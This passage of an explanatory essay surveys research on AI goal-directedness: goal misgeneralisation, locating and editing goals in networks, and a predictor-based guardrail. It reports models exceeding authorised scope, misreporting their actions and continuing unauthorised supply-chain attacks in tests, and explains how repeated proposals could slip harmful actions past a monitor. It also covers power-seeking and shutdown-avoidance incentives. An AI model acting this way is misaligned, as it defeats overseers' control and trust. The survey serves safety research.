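Arike and colleagues compared different models, so their results can't establish whether reward training made the best one more persistent. Persistence in a test like this is also good behaviour. A model that abandoned its assigned goal under pressure would be worse at carrying out harmful plans, but other people could misdirect it more easily.

A model that wants to follow instructions and a model that has come to want the original outcome would get the same score for resisting drift. A useful extension could distinguish them by having the person who assigned the goal change it halfway through. The model that wants to follow instructions should switch to the new goal as readily as it resisted the competing pressures, while the other should be slower to give up the original goal or look for ways to finish it anyway.

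### The 2023 prediction

The participant who made the forecast about AI novels in the discussion of Soares's essay, dated December 2025, predicted more broadly that AIs could handle long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". They expected most of AI systems' goal-directed behaviour to come from scaffolds that prompt for it.

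The prediction's date has passed, but nobody can score the part about systems staying as tool-like as GPT-4, because the participants never agreed on what that meant. The person who made the prediction suggested judging it without a formal definition, for instance by asking AI researchers how much a system seems to want things. A survey would settle the bet, but it would measure researchers' impressions, which might depend mainly on which side of the argument they already favoured.

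A system is goal-directed across situations, rather than just following instructions, if the same outcome helps predict what it does under many unrelated instructions. The prediction would be right if some systems succeeded at long tasks without becoming more goal-directed in this sense, pursuing only what they had been told to pursue.

By that standard, the agent that pursued the goal in its prompt for 100,000 tokens is mild evidence for the prediction. It doesn't confirm the prediction, because keeping one goal under pressure isn't the same as completing a difficult project, and Arike and colleagues weren't looking for outcomes that the agent pursued under every prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys is slight evidence against the prediction, since the model brought that attraction to a task whose instructions gave the keys no value. But the attraction wasn't a plan, and when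 there was no door to open, it rarely stopped the model from reaching the goal.

Another participant in the discussion raised the possibility, left out of the prediction, that wants can be temporary. Some human wants, such as staying warm, last a lifetime, but others form and disappear without any effort to preserve them. The participant compared these to an apple pie business that may open when pies are profitable and close when they aren't. Someone replied that such a business serves its owner's wants for money or status, which do persist. The participant who made the comparison suspected that wants that respond to experience in this way might be a more basic structure than a fixed utility function, and more likely to appear in AI.

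If that is right, a model could pursue an outcome persistently during a project and have no tendency to protect it afterwards. Measuring persistence within a task wouldn't show whether the model would keep pursuing the outcome once the reason for it was gone. To test that, researchers would have to remove the reason, for example by telling the model that the user no longer needs the result, and observe whether it stops.

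## Finding and changing the goal inside a trained network

Developers may want to change an agent's goal because they specified it badly, because training produced a goal they didn't specify, or because they have changed their minds. If the network represents the goal in one place, they could edit it there and keep everything else the agent has learned. If the goal is spread across all the agent's skills and habits, they may have to retrain the agent.

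### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes both possibilities in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. A cleanly goal-directed system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. In a messy system, behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him and treats it as a matter of degree.

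Carlsmith places humans somewhere between explicit reasoning and reliance on heuristics. People can work out how to do almost any task, often on the first try. But someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and a bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Carlsmith thinks varied environments favour explicit reasoning, while pressure to act quickly in familiar situations favours heuristics.

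His distinction implies different results when someone edits a goal.

| | Clean system | Messy system |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Small, in one place | Large, or in many places |
| Skill at pursuing the new goal | High at once | Low until further training |
| Influence of the old goal | None | Returns in some situations |

Carlsmith illustrates the loss of skill with two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals even when he is trying to be efficient. Changing what a messy system ultimately pursues could likewise make it less skilled.

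A system whose goals and abilities are mixed together can still be dangerous, as humans show. But a tiny change during training is less likely to redirect all of its abilities toward a new goal. This makes the sudden switch of target that porby describes in predictors less plausible, but also makes deliberate correction harder.

### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a method that would work best on a network whose goal is cleanly separated from its search process. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that researchers who could read a network well enough should "just retarget the search". They would find the network's general search process and its own concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searched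 for ways to achieve this target, regardless of which goal training had produced.

Wentworth assumes that the network has developed a search process that works for many targets, and that it represents the desired target in a form researchers can find and use. The method also requires that no other goal in the network still influences its actions. For example, giving a car's planner a new destination wouldn't fully redirect the car if a separate habit still made it follow every sign to the airport.

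Wentworth expects researchers would have to write the target in the network's internal language, because they probably wouldn't find it there ready-made. They might also have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search was still forming. He guesses "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that the network might have only very fuzzy concepts of what people care about.

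In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics mostly attacked the assumption of a general search. One pointed out that a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It has to generate a few promising ones, and its method for generating them may be specific to the old goal. Suppose a route finder stores every junction's exact distance to the airport and always takes the road that reduces that distance. If someone changes the destination entry to the harbour but not the stored distances, the route finder will still direct the car to the airport.

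Wentworth replied that a system can produce its own shortcuts for each new goal. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination as a useful estimate. This way of producing shortcuts depends on the environment but not on the goal, so it would still work after retargeting.

Another critic gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. If it were asked to keep as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its trained estimates of which positions win and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The critic expected most trained systems to be specialised in this way, so a retargeted system would lose to systems trained for their goals from the start. A defender of the proposal accepted that a retargeted system might be less efficient but thought it could still be good enough if competition was mild.

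Wentworth also argued from human flexibility. Over a couple of years, one of his colleagues had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderate online debates and ship books abroad by Christmas. The colleague evidently had a search process that accepted new targets. Such a process also works on subproblems, so Wentworth would change only the "outermost call". For example, a driver who stops for fuel on the way to the airport should get a new final destination but still be able to look for fuel. The first critic found this design plausible but expected real systems to rely more on trained intuition than on search.

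### Skills that survive while the goal goes wrong

Some trained agents keep their skills in new surroundings but use them to reach the wrong outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from ordinary failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour $\tau$:

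$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first is the probability of the behaviour if the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The second is its probability if the agent is a "device" (follows some unoptimised policy $d$). The weights $\eta$ give the observer's starting beliefs. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but, on average, pursuit of a reward function explains its behaviour better than the device hypothesis does. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on the observer's starting beliefs, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

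Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right instead of to find coins. The coin still had some effect, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

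Training had not distinguished the two goals, because both led to the same reward. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue the colour more than the shape. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When keys were plentiful, the agent still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although this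 delayed its reward. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys looks similar, though the model may have learned it from text.

These agents show that training can fix a goal less firmly than it fixes skills, but not that the network stores the goal in a separate place. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting one wouldn't necessarily have corrected the other.

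Further training can correct an agent's goal without destroying its skill. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it continued training in levels where the coin had moved, even though it received no information about reward in those levels. But this training adjusts the whole network and doesn't reveal where the goal was.

### A maze solver and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks inside a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

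The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Cheese appearing nearby seems to have activated the network's pursuit of it.

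About halfway through the network, its internal activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels had high values where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the deciding square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Even a perfect edit wouldn't change every move, because the old and new locations often lie in the same direction.

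They then raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel. Without any retraining, the network often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding place in the maze. They measured this control by calculating the typical probability of each correct move on the path to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all eleven. Even at 0.695 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

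Real cheese on a square drew the network there more effectively than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. It was also harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top right corner. The old goal still influenced the network, as we would expect in a messy system.

The edits may also have changed a belief instead of a goal. The channels represent where the cheese is, and after an edit the network acted as if the cheese had moved. A driver who is told that the airport is in the harbour will go to the harbour, but she still wants to reach the airport. To replace the goal, researchers would have to make the network seek something else while it still represented the cheese's location correctly. Retargeting through false beliefs would be a poor way to control a capable agent, because the agent might arrive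 and notice that there was no cheese.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Two studies from 2025 looked for a planner inside networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Both studies used a type of network that processes each position several times before moving. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in world model or search procedure.

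In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as expected if the network was improving a plan. The routes grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and the agent appeared to abandon routes that turned out to be blocked.

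To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short solution and a long one. They altered the network's activity to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random edit |
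|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied widely, but the difference is large enough to show that the plans influenced behaviour. After a successful edit, the agent still put every box on a target, so Bush and colleagues had changed its plan but not its goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of a similar network's planning procedure from its weights. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 stored planned routes. Erasing the information these channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen route channels cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain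 the difference.

Some of the network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They encode how each push changes a box's position, which makes them part of a learned world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a failed route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

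This is good evidence that ordinary reward training can produce a planner that researchers can find, and it fits Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models. But the planner is always used to put boxes on target squares. The agent can handle new target squares because it sees them on the board, much as a goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input. Keeping boxes away from the targets would require more than a new location, and neither study tested such a change.

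### Separate weights for separate goals

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research, describes a direct attempt at Wentworth's proposal. The author trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, with about 5 million parameters. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, for a billion steps. The game rewards a series of achievements that involve gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters, which the author hoped would encourage long-term reasoning about different goals.

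Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its internal activity, but probes given only the game's raw observations did about as well, because the agent's surroundings and possessions usually make the next useful task obvious. So the probes' accuracy was not evidence that the agent represented a goal. Editing the agent's activity along the directions the probes identified also didn't make it pursue other goals.

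Changing the weights worked better. Copies of the agent were trained on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and some of their changed weights were then copied into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy on the new reward.

Each goal involved its own set of weights, and the author had to train on the new reward to find them, so this is weaker evidence of a small, separate component that holds the goal than it first appears. The author suspects that the transplant strengthened an existing reflex, such as gathering coal when coal is nearby, rather than giving a general planner a new target. Most of the new goals were also useful for the original reward, so the agent already had much of the skill it needed. The results don't show that the same method could make the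 agent pursue an arbitrary goal.

The method came from work on language models. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues recovered much of the benefit of fine-tuning a language model by transplanting a small subset of its weights. This shows that the changes responsible for a new skill can sit in a small part of the network, but it doesn't show the same for a goal. The Craftax author suggests that language models might be easier to retarget than game-playing agents, because their training text covers almost anything developers might want them to pursue.

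In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, editing the activity that their probes had read didn't change GPT-OSS-20B's moves. The readable channels in the smaller maze solver did affect its behaviour, so a method that works in a small network may not work in a larger one.

### Training that could make goals replaceable

Developers might make goals easier to replace by changing the training itself. The idea comes from simulations of evolution that Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published in 2005. They evolved circuits made of simple logic gates, and every 20 generations they switched between two goals:

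$$(x \oplus y) \land (z \oplus w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x \oplus y) \lor (z \oplus w)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Both goals require the circuit to check whether $x$ differs from $y$ and whether $z$ differs from $w$. Under the first goal, the circuit should output true only if both pairs differ, while under the second, one differing pair is enough. A circuit built for the first goal gives the right answer to the second for only 8 of the 16 possible inputs, no better than random guessing. But if the circuit has a separate part for each comparison and another that combines the results, evolution can adapt it to the other goal by changing only the combining part.

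Circuits that evolved under these switching goals became modular, meaning they had fairly independent parts, while those that evolved toward a constant goal did not. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that simulated evolution normally finds tangled designs because they are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even if evolution starts with a modular design, there is almost always a new connection between the parts that would improve performance, so the modularity soon disappears.

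According to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), varying goals that share sub-goals lead to modular designs and faster evolution, especially when the goals are hard. Random changes of environment did not produce modularity. Modularity declines when goals stop varying, so a network that became modular in varied training might lose this property if developers then trained it for a long time on one task.

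Even alternating goals don't always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports no increase in modularity in simulated gene networks of hosts and parasites, even when only half of the target changed. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, instead produced modular networks by penalizing connections. These networks also adapted more easily than networks selected only for performance, so varying goals may be unnecessary.

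Deep learning researchers have also produced modular networks, but mostly through this second kind of pressure. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a penalty during training made small game-playing networks divide into modules, but performance collapsed when the penalty was too strong. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that a penalty inspired by noise encourages modular connections and helps networks handle new combinations of familiar elements. Neither result reproduces Kashtan and Alon's effect, and it remains unclear whether varying the goals would have that effect on a large network trained by gradient descent.

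Modularity alone wouldn't guarantee a replaceable goal. The game-playing networks had one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement, and each could contain part of both the goal and the planner. In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, the easily changed part selects between two ways of combining the same comparisons, so changing it wouldn't adapt a circuit to a goal that needed a different comparison.

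Language models already train on instructions that recombine many shared sub-goals, such as finding a fact, checking it and writing it up. This resembles Kashtan and Alon's varying goals, except that their circuits received no information about the current goal. Evolution had to rewire the circuits after every switch, which favoured designs that were easy to rewire. A language model receives the instruction as input and can change its behaviour without any change to its weights. Training on varied instructions therefore rewards a model for responding to new requests, but does little to make any lasting goal in its weights easy to edit.

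### From small agents to large models

The experiments give much stronger evidence that small agents can be partly steered than that their goals can be completely replaced. The Sokoban networks contain a real planner, but it serves only one purpose. The maze solver represents its target in a readable form, but that target is an object in a particular place. Wentworth's method would need a usable representation of something like the user's intention, which has no physical location and is hard for people to define. The maze solver also continued to favour the corner after the edits, so it fails the requirement that no other goal remains.

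Finding and changing the goal could be easier or harder in a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B has roughly 4,000 times as many parameters as the Craftax agent, and a general assistant handles far more kinds of task than a Sokoban player. Carlsmith's argument about flexibility gives some reason to expect such a model to have a more general planner. But a larger network also has room for many more specialised heuristics, and the critics of Wentworth's proposal expect training to fill it with them.

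Researchers could test retargeting more directly by training a language model to pursue an unwanted outcome across many unrelated requests. A second team, which wasn't told the outcome, would try to find it and replace it with another. If the edit worked, the model would pursue the new outcome about as well as a model trained for it from the start, including on tasks that nobody used to design the edit. It would also keep its other abilities and show no sign of pursuing the old outcome in situations chosen to bring it out. Even then, the result would apply to a goal that people had put there deliberately, which may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

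## Adding a goal from outside when the system is used

A world model and planner without a goal do nothing until someone gives them a goal. The whole system then pursues an outcome, though none of its parts did before. Whether this is safe depends on what the person supplies, what the machine supplies, and whether anything else in the machine influences its actions.

### Splitting an agent between a person and a machine

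We can divide an agent into four components: goals, planning capacity, situational awareness (knowledge of its circumstances), and implementation capacity (the means to carry out its actions, such as hands, money, employees or access to a computer). A person has all four, but people have always split them among themselves too, for instance by hiring consultants or contractors.

| Component | With a planning adviser | With an agentic tool |
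|---|---|---|
| Goals | User | User |
| Situational awareness | User, who describes the situation | User for choosing the task, tool for details it meets on the way |
| Planning capacity | Adviser | Tool |
| Implementation capacity | User | Tool |

A chatbot that suggests how to negotiate a salary is a planning adviser. It has only the information the user gives it, and the user can ignore its advice. An agentic tool is more like a web developer with a design brief, who doesn't know all the client's reasons for wanting the site but solves most problems without asking. Unlike an adviser's user, who sees each step before it happens, the tool's user may see only the result.

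Either arrangement can go wrong if the planner has an ulterior motive. A human adviser may have one too, as a broker does when he earns a commission on the funds he recommends. Planning doesn't require such a motive. A homeowner choosing better locks can work out how to burgle her own house without wanting to burgle it. But training a strong general planner may accidentally give it a goal, and a developer could add one deliberately.

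An ulterior motive is hard to detect when it doesn't make the user's results worse. Suppose three suppliers sell the same pump at the same price, and an adviser always recommends the same supplier. The advice is as good as any other, so the results look fine. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys was similar. A user could notice such a motive by comparing advice across many unrelated requests, but would probably miss one that affects only rare cases.

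A planner can also be biased without having a motive. Some friends, for example, would never suggest breaking the law, whatever the problem. This limits the plans they offer but doesn't steer every plan toward one outcome, so it is much less worrying than a motive.

### A written goal behind a guardrail

Most language-model agents are agentic tools in this sense. A scaffold stores the goal as text, so people can change it without the network edits that Wentworth's proposal would require. The text can also specify which decisions the agent should stop and ask a person about.

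Bengio and colleagues propose checking such a system's actions with their Scientist AI predictor, whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Suppose a factory's scaffold contains the goal "get the packing line running by Friday". It sends this goal to a language model, along with a record of events so far, and the model proposes an action. Before carrying it out, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a harmful event $H$ is, such as a serious breach of the factory's computers. It asks once on the assumption that it takes the proposed action $a$, and once on the assumption that it takes a safe default $a_0$, such as waiting and telling the supervisor. The scaffold then calculates

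$$\Delta = \max\Bigl\{0,\; \operatorname{logit} Q\bigl(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(a)\bigr) - \operatorname{logit} Q\bigl(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(a_0)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

where $c$ is the context, including earlier actions, and logit denotes the log-odds. If $\Delta$ is below a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold takes the action, records the result and asks the model for the next one. Otherwise it takes the default. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three proposals might come out as follows.

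| Proposed action | Risk if taken | Risk of waiting | $\Delta$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a part from the usual supplier | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 | Release |
| Install a controller update from the manufacturer | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.41 | Release |
| Log in with a colleague's password | 2.0% | 0.10% | 3.0 | Block |

This loop is safer than letting the model act unchecked, because the model doesn't evaluate its own proposals. People can also read and change the goal, the threshold and the definition of harm. If the predictor is accurate, the guardrail will block a harmful action even when the model proposes it in pursuit of a hidden goal.

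However, the threshold permits larger increases in risk when the situation is already dangerous. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action can raise a 0.1% risk to just under 0.165%, or a 10% risk to about 15%. If earlier actions have made waiting dangerous, later actions will look better by comparison. The separate limit on the whole deployment avoids this, because it compares the deployment with one in which the system always abstains.

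The check also depends on having a safe default. Bengio and colleagues define the check for releasing answers, where withholding an answer is usually harmless. They note that a system taking actions needs a conservative fallback. In the factory, waiting is probably safe before the repair starts, but it may be dangerous if the agent has already switched off a cooling pump.

Repeated proposals can also get a harmful action past the guardrail. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1 in 100 harmful actions, and the model proposes a new one each time the guardrail blocks the last. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 harmful proposals gets through. The scaffold should therefore limit the number of attempts and then pass the problem to a person.

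Training the model on the results of its projects with the guardrail in place would be worse. Harmful proposals that the predictor missed would be rewarded when they helped complete a project, so the model could learn which kinds of harm the predictor misses, even if no one intended this. The safety theorem for Scientist AI doesn't rule this out, because it covers the predictor and not agents that people build around it.

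### Danger in the plan or in the planner

In an online conversation in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a powerful planner would be safer if it only wrote plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose those plans. He said that if the system designed nanomachines, it would make no obvious difference whether the system sent DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retyped them into an email.

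Ngo asked why a planner couldn't produce plans the way the brain's visual cortex recognises objects, without pursuing an outcome. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path to an outcome and any system that finds good plans is selecting for outcomes. He illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind and wants nothing, but following its outputs could still be disastrous, because some ways to get more paperclips involve killing people.

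Ngo then distinguished between an agent that pursues a goal in its actual situation and a planner that answers questions about situations it isn't in. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about hypothetical situations. He also pointed out that the planner would become dangerous, without any internal change, if someone described the actual world to it as its hypothetical situation. He thought the danger came from "the structure of planning". A scaffold gives a model this kind of description of the actual world each time it prompts the model for its next action.

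*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) takes a similar position. A speaker in the essay's dialogue says people often blame the AI that makes the decisions when the problem is "the actual raw difficulty of the search". It is hard to find powerful plans, and also hard to specify a search that finds them but excludes the catastrophic ones.

A search can favour harmful plans even when harm is not part of its goal. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 1,000 has a disastrous side effect. One in a million harmless plans meets the user's target, but one in 1,000 disastrous plans does, because ignoring side effects makes the target easier to reach. A planner that picks at random from the plans that meet the target will pick a disastrous one about half the time. A more precise target might help, but only if the user thinks to rule out the side effect.

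Yudkowsky is right that writing a plan down doesn't make it safe, but the planner's motives still affect how well people can check the plan. If the search ignored a side effect, people may see it easily, or a second predictor may find it. A planner that wants the side effect has a reason to choose plans that hide it. Training a planner on people's approval can also favour hidden side effects, even if the planner wants only approval. Ngo anticipated this objection and began to suggest plans with only broad details, which would leave less room for anything hidden.

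A planner without ulterior motives therefore helps more when people can understand its plans. It helps a lot with a plan to repair a packing line, which an engineer can read step by step, but much less with a DNA sequence whose effects nobody can work out.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Choosing the goal ourselves also doesn't avoid instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a theorem about any decision procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a goal or reward function. They compare how often different values of $\theta$ lead the procedure to choose an outcome from set $A$ or set $B$.

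Suppose a car comes to a fork. The left road leads only to the airport, and the right road leads to a roundabout with exits for the harbour, the station and the stadium. The passenger can rank the four destinations in 24 ways. The airport comes first in 6 of these rankings, and one of the other three comes first in 18. So the right road leads to the favourite destination in three quarters of the rankings.

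The theorem generalises this count. Take any $\theta$ for which the procedure favours $A$, and rearrange which outcome gets which value. The procedure is retargetable $n$ times over from $A$ to $B$ if each such $\theta$ has $n$ rearrangements that make it favour $B$, and no two values of $\theta$ share a rearrangement. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given $\theta$,

$$\#\{\theta' : B \text{ favoured}\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : A \text{ favoured}\}$$

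At the fork, $n = 3$. If the airport is first in a ranking, swapping the airport with any of the other three destinations gives a ranking that favours the right road.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, two make death the best outcome and four favour staying alive. Similarly, if the left road in the first example led to the car being switched off, most rankings would favour keeping it on. This would be true even if the car had no desire to survive, because being switched off would rule out three destinations.

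The procedure doesn't have to find the best outcome. If it picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random, it avoids the ghost two thirds of the time. However, a procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the early algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, whatever items the reward function favoured. An algorithm that explores further can learn to stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which is worth more. The theorem therefore applies to the same flexibility that makes a supplied goal useful. A system that can pursue almost any goal can also pursue the many goals that are easier to achieve if nobody switches it off.

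But the theorem counts possible goals without weighting them by how often people choose them. If 90% of passengers want to go to the airport, the car should take the left road 90% of the time. A user can deliberately choose one of the less common rankings, such as one that puts switching off on request above every other outcome. The result explains why a carelessly chosen goal may favour staying on, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a particular product is to resist being switched off.

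The result also depends on what the goal ranks. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and dies unless it moves down. If the goal ranks final outcomes, most rankings favour moving down, because that leaves more outcomes reachable. If the goal ranks only the five moves, down comes first in one fifth of the rankings. Turner and Tadepalli consider goals that rank moves less worrying but less useful in practice.

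### The pressure to let systems act

If these systems are risky because they act, people could use AI only for advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool" AIs that work like a map program, which shows a route and leaves the driving to a person. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued for a large collection of AI services with limited tasks instead of one general agent.

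Gwern argued against tool AIs in 2016 on two grounds. The first is that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for people. Suppose a project has 500 steps and a system takes two seconds for each. It can finish alone in about 17 minutes, but if a person spends two minutes approving each step, the project takes about 17 hours. The second is that agents are better at thinking because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which tools to use.

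The first argument is strong against requiring approval for every step, but weaker against requiring it occasionally. If a guardrail refers 2% of the steps to a person, the same project takes about 37 minutes. The second argument shows that a capable system has to make choices, but a scaffold can make some of them by following written rules, as Bengio and colleagues propose. Neither argument implies that the system needs a goal of its own. Drexler's services could include agentic tools, as long as each had a limited task.

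The industry's direction in 2026 supports Gwern's prediction about demand. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed its next model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, and planned to offer it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Most users still give such agents their tasks in writing, so the demand is mainly for agentic tools, not for systems that choose their own projects.

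### GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to Rai's article, internal tests found that the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

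The same model had become less prone to stopping before a task is finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes how difficult it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Soares expected this persistence from systems that are good at long tasks, but here the obstacles can include limits set by the user.

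A simple model shows how this can happen without a hidden goal. Suppose an agent finishes a task 60% of the time if it stays within its scope, and 90% of the time if it uses a tool without permission. It acts as if it were maximising

$$\Pr(\text{task finished}) - \lambda\,[\text{went out of scope}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if it went out of scope and 0 otherwise. The agent will use the tool if $\lambda$ is below 0.3. A user who writes "never go out of scope" is asking for a $\lambda$ larger than any possible gain, but training determines how much weight the agent gives to that sentence. Training that rewards finished tasks and overlooks unauthorised steps would tend to lower $\lambda$. This may not be what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

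Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

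In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued its attacks after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Sometimes it identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but took it anyway, because the action seemed harmless or nothing explicitly forbade it. In those cases the model had evidently understood the limit, so a clearer instruction might not have been enough. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said that awareness of being in a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour.

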